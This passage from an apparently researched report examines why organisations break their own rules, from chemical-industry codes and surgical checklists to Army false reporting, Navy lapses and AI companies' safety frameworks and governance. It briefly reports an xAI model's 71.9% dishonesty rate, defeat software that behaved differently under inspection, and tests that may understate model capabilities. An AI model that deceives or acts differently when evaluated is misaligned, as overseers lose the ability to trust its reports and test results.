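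Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of reductions at that rate. The lack of any benefit is more certain than the exact size of the increase. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no average reduction among members, and found increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis.

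Neither study establishes that members broke their promise. The programme had no rule about how much to cut, and pollution was falling across the industry, so a member could fall well behind its competitors and still report a reduction every year, as the code required. Some members may also have skipped the required practices, but emissions data cannot distinguish them from members that held every required meeting and wrote every required plan to no effect.

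Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 member plants each year, depending on the statistical method. One possible reason is that an explosion is public and expensive for the company, while a small rise in emissions is neither. King and Lenox argued that the programme was meant to protect the industry's reputation, which the association could do by changing what people thought of chemical companies as well as by reducing pollution.

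### What outside certification added

The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced in 2002 that members would need independent certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the scheme in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and plants to check that it had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the certificates did not certify any level of emissions. The scheme began in 2005, every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007, and certificates lasted three years.

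Two studies compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at non-members' plants over the same years, which cancels out new regulations or technology that affected both groups equally. In the published version of their paper, which covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, Vidovic and colleagues (2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But if the auditors did their job, members were now following the rule and it still made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents, which is good evidence that the rule was ineffective.

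Certification may have had little left to add. Vidovic and colleagues report that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things.

Other research is more favourable to certification. Responsible Care's certification scheme was modelled on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than other plants did. These plants had generally chosen to be certified, whereas Responsible Care's members had to be certified or leave the association. Companies that want to improve may benefit more from an audit than those that only want to keep their membership, although the studies do not test this explanation.

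King has since written in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, but also have a way to discipline members, such as pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The US nuclear industry's peer reviewers, for example, had the backing of a regulator. Responsible Care's certification provided third-party checks, but checking procedures gives campaigners and regulators little to act on if emissions stay the same.

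### Surgical checklists, on paper and in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization introduced a 19-point checklist for surgery in 2009. Staff go through it before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the theatre. They confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Unlike a promise to reduce waste, the checklist is a rule that an observer in the room can see staff follow or ignore.

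Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* summarises an early study of the surgical safety checklist, published by Haynes and colleagues in 2009. After hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted it, and the Canadian province of Ontario encouraged all of its hospitals to do so.

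Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues asked Ontario's acute-care hospitals when they had started using a surgical checklist, then compared patient records from the three months before with those from the three months after (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014). None of the outcomes they examined at the 101 hospitals improved, including deaths, complications, readmissions and length of stay. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. According to NEJM Journal Watch, each period covered more than 100,000 procedures, and 0.71% of patients died in the earlier one, which is about 700 deaths. If the checklist had cut deaths by almost half, as in the 2009 study, the later period would have had over 300 fewer deaths. Urbach and colleagues would have been very unlikely to miss a drop that large, but they could have missed a much smaller benefit.

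So either the staff did not really carry out the checklist, or they did and it did not help. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health favoured the first explanation in an editorial published alongside the study. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that he doubted the hospitals' own accounts of how faithfully they had used it. The date a hospital adopted the checklist shows when it had a rule, but not whether staff followed it in a particular operation.

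Studies that put observers in the operating room support his doubts. Hospitals in Colorado reported that they used surgical safety checklists as standard practice, although a statewide survey suggested that use was inconsistent. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) arranged for trained staff at ten hospitals to watch 854 operations and record whether the team completed each part of the checklist. Compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties. These hospitals had joined a project to improve quality, so they may well have been more careful than most.

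Gaps in compliance can be large and easy to overlook. *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* found full compliance in only 103 of 267 operations. It also cites a study by Vogts and colleagues in which staff carried out the opening stage in 99 of 100 operations but the final stage in only two. They completed an average of 56% of the items in the opening stage. Asking only whether staff used the checklist could have missed both the skipped stage and the skipped items.

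Non-compliance probably doesn't explain the whole Ontario result. In the 2009 study, outcomes improved even though staff did not complete every item, so partial use can apparently help in some places. Ontario's patients also had much lower recorded rates of death and complications before the checklist arrived, which left less room for improvement. Three months may also be too short for surgical teams to change how they work together. Some researchers think the 2009 improvement came from a change in culture that accompanied the checklist. If they are right, a hospital that was only told to use the form would have lacked the main cause of the improvement.

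Observers would need to record which items staff completed in each operation and link those records to the patient's outcome. If patients did better after fully completed checklists, the problem in Ontario was probably poor compliance; if not, the checklist itself might be ineffective. The comparison could still mislead, because teams that complete every item may be more careful in other ways, and teams facing an emergency may skip items for patients who were already more likely to die.

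### A hiring law that leaves employers to decide whether it applies

Observation works for checklists because everyone knows which operations should have one. Outsiders don't know where New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools applies. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use such a tool to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. But it covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the employer is the one who knows how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

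A researcher who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law. The company may not use any automated tool, or it may use one to rank applicants but maintain that its recruiters make up their own minds, in which case it owes no audit. The researcher can count published audits but cannot calculate a compliance rate, because she does not know how many companies owed one. A low count could mean that many companies are breaking the law or that the law covers hardly any of them. Only an investigator who can ask employers how they use their tools can determine which is true.

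### AI rules in US civilian agencies

In a December 2023 review of AI at 23 civilian agencies, the US Government Accountability Office found that 10 had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty agencies had listed their current and planned uses of AI, about 1,200 in total, but only five of the lists were complete and accurate. Two lists included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

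Some of these failures began in the White House. Agencies had to plan how they would follow AI guidance that the Office of Management and Budget had not yet written. Another White House office had not told agencies which of them had to carry out certain duties on regulating AI. An agency that failed to produce a plan in these circumstances was missing a rule that one of these offices should have supplied.

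GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Agencies had implemented four by July 2025, according to a later GAO report. Some of the other 31 concerned guidance or templates that did not exist, so they can't all be counted as broken rules. At least one of the four successes is also doubtful. GAO had asked the budget office for a public roadmap of its planned AI policies, and closed that recommendation because an executive order by President Biden listed actions and deadlines. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the recommendation still counts as implemented.

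Agencies did not lack rules in general. In the same report, GAO counted 94 AI requirements, current as of July 2025, that applied across the government or affected all of it. They came from laws, executive orders and official guidance. The count does not measure how many of these requirements agencies had met.

The Department of Agriculture requires every computer system to have an authorisation to operate, which an official grants after a security assessment. In a report issued on 12 May 2026, the department's inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 AI uses had no authorisation and did not appear in its security tracking system. MeriTalk reports that two of the other nine lacked required security documents, which leaves seven that complied. The 2020 defence audit inspected too few AI projects to show how common its findings were, but this audit covered the department's whole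 list of AI uses and found that 89% lacked authorisation.

This was clearly a case of an ignored rule. The authorisation requirement applied to all computer systems, so it covered these ones without a special AI policy. The inspector general said the department had put introducing AI ahead of security and governance. The auditors warned that the systems "could be vulnerable", which does not mean that anyone had broken into them.

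The department also lacked rules of its own. It missed the budget office's deadlines to write a policy on generative AI by December 2025 and to put minimum safeguards in place for its most important AI systems by April 2026. As with the Pentagon's late charter, failing to set a local rule violated a higher-level order.

Even the figure of 82 may be too low. The department compiled its list by asking its offices once a year what AI they used, and the inspector general could not confirm that the answers were complete. He warned that relying on self-reporting could create "a false sense of security" and leave staff using AI tools that the department did not know about. Jamison (2026) reports in *OIG Finds Cybersecurity, Governance Gaps in USDA AI Systems* that the auditors recommended continuously reviewing the list and assessing the risks of any AI before it goes onto the department's network.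 The department agreed to make changes by the end of 2026.

### Which findings apply to AI companies?

The finding that self-reports are unreliable carries over most easily to AI, because it does not depend on anything peculiar to surgery or farming. Colorado's hospitals believed that checklists were standard practice, and they had less reason to exaggerate than a company about to launch a product. Checking whether staff ran a test should be easier at an AI company than at a hospital, because testing a model normally leaves computer records that an auditor with access could examine months later, though those records would not show whether anyone had thought about the result.

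Audits that cover only procedure, such as the outside review that Anthropic promised, may not improve results. Auditors for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, also checked procedures, and certification did not reduce emissions. The comparison isn't exact, because the law already required most of what those auditors checked. AI companies have far fewer legal duties, so an outside reviewer might find more to correct.

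It is harder to say whether the finding about who joins applies to AI. Dirtier chemical firms were more likely to sign up, but the first AI companies to sign the White House commitments seem to have been those whose practices already matched them. If so, comparing signatories with other companies would make the commitments look more effective than they were, whereas in the chemical industry the bias could have gone either way.

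The estimates of how much a code changes behaviour depend most on conditions that the AI industry lacks. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions reports in a common format and well over a thousand firms outside the programme to compare with its members. They noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Only 12 AI companies had frameworks for SaferAI to grade in 2025, and the danger a model poses can't be measured in a standard unit, as arsenic emissions can be measured in pounds. King and Lenox did not use accidents to judge chemical companies because they were too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance, and the catastrophes that AI frameworks are meant to prevent should be rarer still. A company could ignore its framework for years and have the same accident record as one that followed every rule.

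## Why do organisations break rules they have accepted?

Following a safety framework takes time and money, so a company that can ignore its framework for years without an accident has a reason to do so. But profit does not explain every breach. The Marine Corps analyst who left the key to a server room on a desk gained almost nothing by it. A larger fine might deter a company that has calculated that breaking the rules is profitable, but it would not help an Army captain who has to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 days.

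### When breaking the rule pays

Economists treat breaking a rule as a bet. Let S be the amount an organisation saves by breaking the rule, p the chance that it gets caught, F the fine, and L everything else it loses if it gets caught, such as customers or contracts. On average, breaking the rule pays if

S > p(F + L)

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that released a model without its promised filter, saves $20 million by launching on time. The fine is $1 million, the most that California's law allows for one violation. If Larkfield is certain to get caught, the release is profitable unless its other losses from getting caught reach $19 million. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, the fine and other losses must total $100 million to deter it, so the other losses must reach $99 million.

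The size of the fine hardly matters here. Doubling the fine to $2 million would lower the necessary L from $99 million to $98 million, while doubling the chance of getting caught would lower it to $49 million.

The expected penalty for breaking a rule can be small, judging by US defence contractors. Among some 74,000 companies, there were three settlements over NIST's controls in under four years. If half the companies were in breach and each one caught paid $4.6 million, as MORSECORP did, the expected penalty for a company in breach would have been about $370 over the whole period. The five-person company whose head testified to Congress had been quoted almost $200,000 to get certified. Even if the expected penalty were a hundred times higher, ignoring the rule would probably still be cheaper.

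On those figures, hardly any contractor should have complied, yet some paid for outside certification before they had to. They may have feared losing contracts, or wanted to protect the data. The condition leaves out the wish to protect the data unless L includes it. But if L can include any motive, the condition is consistent with every possible choice and so can't predict which one an organisation will make.

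Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better example of deliberate rule-breaking. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes how software in the cars detected emissions inspections and kept pollution within the legal limit only while they lasted. Engineers raised objections with management but did not go to the authorities. The software's whole purpose was to lower p, the chance of being caught. By 2017 the scandal had cost the company $30 billion, so if anyone at Volkswagen did the calculation, they badly misjudged either p or the losses, L. Deterrence depends on people's beliefs about p and L, which can be wrong.

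xAI did not hide its breach. It published the 71.9% dishonesty rate itself, so it cannot have been relying on a low chance of detection. If it weighed the costs at all, it must have expected the losses to be small, which was reasonable at a time when no law specifically required it to follow its framework. There is no public evidence that it did weigh them.

The condition also treats a company as if it were one person. A manager who earns a bonus for launching on time does not pay the company's fine, so the manager can expect to gain from a breach even when the company expects to lose.

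### Pressure on judgement

Many rules apply only after somebody has judged that a case falls under them. If one answer would be very expensive, that person can favour the other without deciding to break a rule.

Holden Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post published the day the company dropped its pledge to pause. The old policy set thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Staff generally understood that a model past these thresholds would need protection even from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

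Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic and, in Karnofsky's view, of little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. But he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence of the pressure but weak evidence about its effect, because people are often the last to notice that their own judgement has been distorted. He also worked for Anthropic and had led the change he was defending, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that other readers were ignoring the financial interests involved. The admission was awkward for the company, which makes it more believable, but it also supported his case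 for dropping the old rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the same incentive among the justifications for the change, but this repeats the argument rather than independently confirming it.

In at least one doubtful case, however, Anthropic accepted a burdensome rule. In May 2025 the company switched on a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But the burden was manageable. The company could build the necessary filters, and Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many busy departments to cooperate on them. He concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

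Pressure can influence a decision most when the evidence is unclear. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, and he expects AI companies to spend a long time in it. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.3-Codex, when it could not reliably measure the model's autonomy and proceeded as if the model lacked it. Pressure could explain that decision, but the decision does not prove that it did, because an unbiased reader of the same tests might have agreed.

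A biased judgement may leave no recorded breach. If staff conclude that a model is below the threshold, the rule requires nothing more of them, and an auditor who checks only whether the company did what its own findings required will report full compliance.

### More rules than time

In 2002 a US Army War College study found that the Army required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 days available. Even a commander who spent all of those days on compulsory training would have had to skip 41 days of it, or about a seventh. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations where companies were preparing for deployment and found none where the companies could complete all their compulsory training and administrative tasks.

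Wong and Gerras (2015), who cite both findings in *Lying to Ourselves*, studied what officers reported when they could not do everything required of them. They spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders and Pentagon staff. Many first insisted that they had never filed a false report, but after about 20 minutes they began to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then gave examples more freely. In one unit, the smartest soldier in a nine-man squad took an online course nine times so that everybody had a certificate. Another unit called its platoons to the radio, told them in three words not to touch women, and reported its quarterly training on sexual assault as done.

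Pentagon staff knew the reports were unreliable, and at least one had written such reports himself. Officers kept filing them because they could rarely admit a gap in practice. A commander who truthfully reported 85% would look worse than colleagues who reported 100%.

Wong and Gerras explain the lack of guilt by "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counselling session that never took place. After signing hundreds of forms that seem pointless, he comes to see signing as a way to get through the paperwork. Distance also reduces guilt, since ticking a box feels less like lying than telling a superior to his face that the training took place.

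Each officer decides privately which rules are trivial enough to skip, and they disagree. Some thought it acceptable not to report a weapon fired by accident, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline. Skipping rules might be a sensible way to run an overloaded army if officers skipped only the trivial ones, but they also break serious ones. After a bomb injured two lieutenants during a handover between units, one captain falsified how far one of them had been standing from the blast, so that nobody would order an evacuation for a possible brain injury. He believed he was protecting his soldiers, who would otherwise have had no leader.

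Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or check reports against records, so the discussions show how officers explained false reports but not how common such reports were. Overload may not be the only cause. The officers also described competition for promotion, which suggests that some false reports were calculated risks taken for personal gain. An Army study from 1970 had already found widespread inaccurate reporting, but a captain quoted in it blamed impossible demands from above, so the Army may have been overloaded then too.

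Having too many rules to follow is an unlikely reason for an AI company to skip one of the few firm limits in its own framework. It is a more plausible reason in US government agencies, which face dozens of AI requirements on top of their other rules. But AI companies may have a mild form of the problem. Karnofsky worries that policies like Anthropic's can divert safety staff from more important work to compliance, and that people who find a safeguard unreasonable will follow its wording while ignoring its purpose.

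### Exceptions that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

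The engineers' inference is tempting because even serious risks rarely end in disaster. Suppose each breach of a rule carries a 1% chance of disaster. An organisation that breaks the rule 20 times still has an 82% chance of avoiding disaster, and its staff may conclude from experience that the rule was too strict.

Scott Snook described a related process, "practical drift", after studying how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Procedures are written on the assumption that every unit will follow them, but each unit adapts them to its own work, often for sensible reasons. This causes no trouble while the units work separately. It becomes dangerous when they have to work together and each assumes that the others are still following the written procedure. In an AI company, a testing team might start running a shorter version of a test while the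 launch team still treats a pass as a pass on the full test.

The US Navy applied Vaughan's idea to itself after two destroyers based in Japan, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, hit merchant ships in separate collisions in the summer of 2017, killing 17 sailors. Navy crews are supposed to hold current certifications in areas such as seamanship and air warfare. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony for GAO, reported that 37% of these certifications had expired by June 2017 for the cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, up from 7% in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications for seamanship. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reported that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its certifications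 and the McCain six of ten, although the Navy objected to the findings.

Many U.S. Navy ships had formal permission to go to sea without the training and equipment that instructions required. The Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019) explains that risk assessment and mitigation plans gave them this permission. A ship with such a plan had arguably not broken the rule. But once exceptions are routine, the organisation has in effect rewritten the rule, while the old text still reassures anyone who reads it. The Navy cancelled all the plans in October 2017 and now requires anyone operating outside the guidance to notify a four-star commander.

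The Navy's strategic review, quoted by Defense Daily, found that leaders had departed from standards to get urgent jobs done, and that these departures had grown until they became "the new normal". This was most apparent in the 7th Fleet, which included the ships in Japan.

A shortage of time explains much of the same evidence. Pendleton reported that the Navy's planned schedules gave ships based in the United States 26% of their time for training and ships based in Japan none. TMJ4's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific Fleet* adds that the operating schedule was the most common reason given for expired certifications. So the schedule probably caused the lapses, and normalisation helps explain why leaders tolerated them for so long.

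GAO had warned leaders in 2015, when it recommended a sustainable schedule. The Defense Department agreed and reported that it had drawn up new schedules, but by August 2017 the cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still not using them. This does not fit well with an explanation in which people gradually stop noticing a problem. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* criticises the strategic review for vague language that excuses senior leaders for their part in the accidents. The criticism is fair, because "normalisation" describes how a culture changes and leaves out the decisions by particular people to keep these ships at sea.

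Pendleton did not claim that expired certifications caused the collisions. When the Navy later assessed 18 ships based in Japan, it judged 15 ready for sea and held back three for more training and maintenance. A lapsed certificate was therefore an unreliable sign of an unfit crew, which may be one reason people had learned to ignore lapses.

### Rules that staff do not know or do not think of

Some people break a rule because they don't know it applies to them. Officials running the Pentagon's Advana platform gave this reason for lacking certain controls. Other people, including many defence contractors, have never read the rule.

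People who know a rule exists may still disagree about what it requires. Karnofsky recalls that some staff at Anthropic thought the ASL-3 security standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access stealing a model's weights. Others thought it required less. An engineer who held the second view could have unknowingly broken the rule as the first group understood it.

If people break rules because they have not thought of them, a reminder should help. McNamara and colleagues tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on real dilemmas. In one, the developer could stay late or download the company's source code to a personal drive and finish at home. About half the participants learned only that the company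 had strong ethical standards. The rest learned that it followed the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and saw a short version of that code.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 situations. Five of the 49 professionals who saw it would have taken the work home, as would six of the 56 who did not.

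The study could have missed a modest effect. In another situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others. With 11 situations, a gap like that can easily arise by chance, but only a larger study could rule out a real difference. The participants also said what they would do in an imaginary job, where they risked nothing by being honest. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

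A general code is also a poor proxy for a specific rule, because "Do not release the model until the filter works" gives a developer much more guidance than a principle about avoiding harm. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that handing out a code does not by itself improve conduct, but weak evidence about the effect of reminding staff of a precise duty.

Nineteen students recognised the situation based on Volkswagen's software, and none of them would have written the cheating program. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write it. People may remember what happened to a real company better than they remember a principle, but students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways.

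Knowing a rule and applying it are also separate skills. After the collisions, the U.S. Navy gave 164 officers surprise tests on ship handling. Of these, 91% passed the written part, but the tests found deficiencies in how officers applied the rules for avoiding collisions.

### How to tell the causes apart

An investigator who finds that Larkfield skipped its filter could look for different traces of each cause.

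| Cause | What the investigator would expect to find | What more rules would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule pays | Breaches where the saving is large and checks are rare | Little, unless they make breaches easier to detect |
| Pressure bends judgement | Close calls that nearly always favour the launch; someone with no stake reads the same results differently | Make it worse, if they raise the price of an unwelcome finding |
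| Too many rules | More required hours than working hours; staff skip even rules that cost the company nothing | Make it worse |
| Exceptions become normal | Exceptions that grow over time and that only newcomers find strange | Often make it worse, because impractical rules need more exceptions |
| Staff do not know the rule | Staff state the rule wrongly when asked, and follow it once somebody explains it | Help if a clear rule replaces a vague one; otherwise add more to overlook |

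Concealment suggests that people knew they were breaking a rule, because they rarely hide conduct that they think is normal or don't know is forbidden. But it does not prove greed. The Army officers also concealed their lapses, and many were trying to satisfy demands that nobody could have met. To distinguish greed from overload, Larkfield could drop some of its less important rules and watch what staff do with the time saved. The problem was overload if they start following the remaining rules properly, and probably money if they launch even earlier.

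Test scores can show signs of pressure on judgement. Larkfield's safeguards apply above a score of 20% on its hacking tasks. If a long run of models scored 18% or 19% and hardly any scored 21% or 22%, an investigator should ask whether staff had repeated the tests until they got a convenient answer. Larkfield might also have innocently produced this pattern by deliberately keeping its models below the threshold, as the rule was meant to encourage. Having someone outside the company rerun the tests would help to show which explanation is right.

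The causes can also follow one another. The Navy first ran a schedule that left no time for training, then used plans that excused ships from the requirement. After two years, expired certifications had reached a level that would once have been alarming. An investigator in 2017 who asked only whether crews knew the rules would have missed most of this.

The U.S. Navy warned in its 2019 review that organisations under stress naturally respond by creating more rules and enforcing compliance. It had cut 63 inspections and visits to give captains back time for training and maintenance, but it had also added a fatigue policy in November 2017. Every ship reported that it complied with the policy, but anecdotal reports suggested that compliance was uneven when crews were busiest and most needed rest.

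## How do organisations enforce their own rules without a regulator?

When an AI company is about to break its own safety framework, usually only its staff can stop it, because they know about the release in advance and have the test results. Whether they can act on what they know depends on how the company divides jobs and powers.

### What has to happen for a rule to stop a release

In the week before Larkfield skipped its filter, its model had scored 35% against a limit of 20%, and the launch was due on Monday.

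Somebody has to be responsible for the rule. If the framework says only that "Larkfield" will install a filter, the testers and the product team may each assume that the other is dealing with it. The person responsible also needs sound evidence before Monday. If the testers had rushed, or had not tried the tricks a real attacker would use, they might have reported 15%, and nobody would have had a reason to object.

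Larkfield then needs a reviewer who is not responsible for the launch. A reviewer in a separate department may still report to the same executive, whose bonus depends on Monday's launch. The reviewer also needs the power to block the launch, or the executive can ignore her objections and go ahead. If the chief executive overrules her, she must be able to go directly to the board before the launch.

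All five of these safeguards must work by Monday. If each works nine times in ten and their failures are unrelated, the rule will stop a bad launch only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice the failures may well be related, since a chief executive who badly wants the launch can weaken several safeguards at once.

Larkfield also needs a dated record of the decision and a consequence for breaking the rule, mainly for the sake of the next launch. Without the record, nobody can tell later whether Larkfield judged that the rule did not apply or just forgot about it. If nobody faces a consequence for a breach, the next launch team will learn that the rule is optional. But the consequence must not fall on the engineer who reported the missing filter, or the next engineer will keep quiet.

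### Review boards that can't refuse

Many organisations give the reviewer's job to a committee. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them described a board that reviewed algorithms, but only five of those boards, all in finance or health care, could stop a project. The one board at a technology company and the one in government could only advise.

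Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers. One interviewee found it hard to get timely work from volunteers because reviewing came second to their main jobs. Four organisations, three of which also had a board, gave one person the power to approve algorithms. Interviewees said this made decisions faster and responsibility clearer, but they worried about conflicts of interest, overwork and what would happen when that person left.

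Money was the most common difficulty, mentioned by 13 of the 17. Seven said colleagues thought this kind of review cost the organisation money because it slowed development. One said the people who did the work were often among the first to lose their jobs because they looked unproductive on measures designed for programmers.

Almost nobody could say how to tell whether a board was working. Some boards counted reviews and approvals, but by that measure a board that approved everything would look successful. Hadley and colleagues argue that boards are among the more effective ways for organisations to govern their own AI. They may be right, but their evidence is the opinion of a small group of people chosen for variety, and nobody measured whether the boards prevented harm. Their more useful finding may be that the powerful boards were in finance and health care, which have regulators and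 were used to formal review before AI arrived.

### Who can stop a launch at the leading AI companies?

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives one person, the responsible scaling officer, the job of approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking major contracts against the policy, and receiving reports of breaches. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides what its wording means. Staff therefore know whom to ask, but the same person can interpret a rule, judge whether the company has met it and suggest a replacement. The officer has also been someone involved in launches. In October 2024 the job passed to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, according to *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

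Every three to six months, the officer and the chief executive approve a report on the risks of Anthropic's models and make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that competitors create much of the same risk anyway.

The trust consists of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can choose a majority of the company's directors, so it could appoint people who took breaches seriously. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewer. But the policy gives it no power to halt a particular launch. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

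Anthropic's rules for reporting breaches are more detailed. Staff can report anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a director must be among the possible recipients. The board receives a summary every quarter, and Anthropic must tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic published its procedure for staff reports in December 2025, although the whistleblowing group AIWI called the publication partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy has much less detail on consequences. Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and "may" tell the public.

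Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied about safety.

That power gained some outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public mission against profit. OpenAI had begun as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court over the change. Each secured conditions before letting it proceed:

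- The committee stays with the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it can require safeguards up to and including halting a release.
- Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes the company's.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to how it governs itself.

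A company would probably not write terms this strong for itself. But at the time of the agreement, all the other directors of the foundation also sat on the company's board. The committee already had the power to halt releases in February 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. Either the committee accepted the company's reading of the disputed clause, or the question never reached it.

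Directors can also find a power hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The episode showed that the directors couldn't enforce an unpopular decision, though it didn't test the framework, because the board had never said that Altman broke a safety rule.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says that when a model reaches a warning threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review and approve the plan for dealing with it. It gives three councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but does not specify which makes the final decision. The laboratory's chief operating officer co-chaired one of the councils. The framework has no procedure for escalating issues to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, or for reporting breaches,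 though a public company of that size has general procedures for both.

| | Anthropic (July 2026 policy) | OpenAI (2025 framework and agreements) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | One or more internal councils |
| Who can overrule them on safety | The board; its approval is needed only when the case rests heavily on competitors' risks | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | Framework does not say |
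| How staff report a breach | Dedicated procedure, with quarterly summaries to the board | General policy for raising concerns | Framework does not say |
| Who outside has a role | A reviewer of procedure, about once a year | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Framework does not say |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to say no, and Anthropic has the most complete procedure for an employee who thinks the company has broken a rule.

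### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic has also published more about its own lapses than its competitors have about theirs. When it revised its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the old one, and its policy page lists four ways it had fallen short (Anthropic, 2026).

| Lapse | What followed |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline | It clarified the deadline and extended it to six months |
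| It replaced the tasks specified for a test of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required | It clarified the clause |
| Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model to do its best, such as letting it reason step by step | It began tracking such gaps |
| In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required margin between current models and dangerous ones | It replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement |

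Anthropic said that none of these had posed more than a minimal risk. A three-day delay sounds harmless, but the weak tests are more worrying. Tests that don't bring out a model's full capabilities can make it look safer than it is, and every later step relies on the result.

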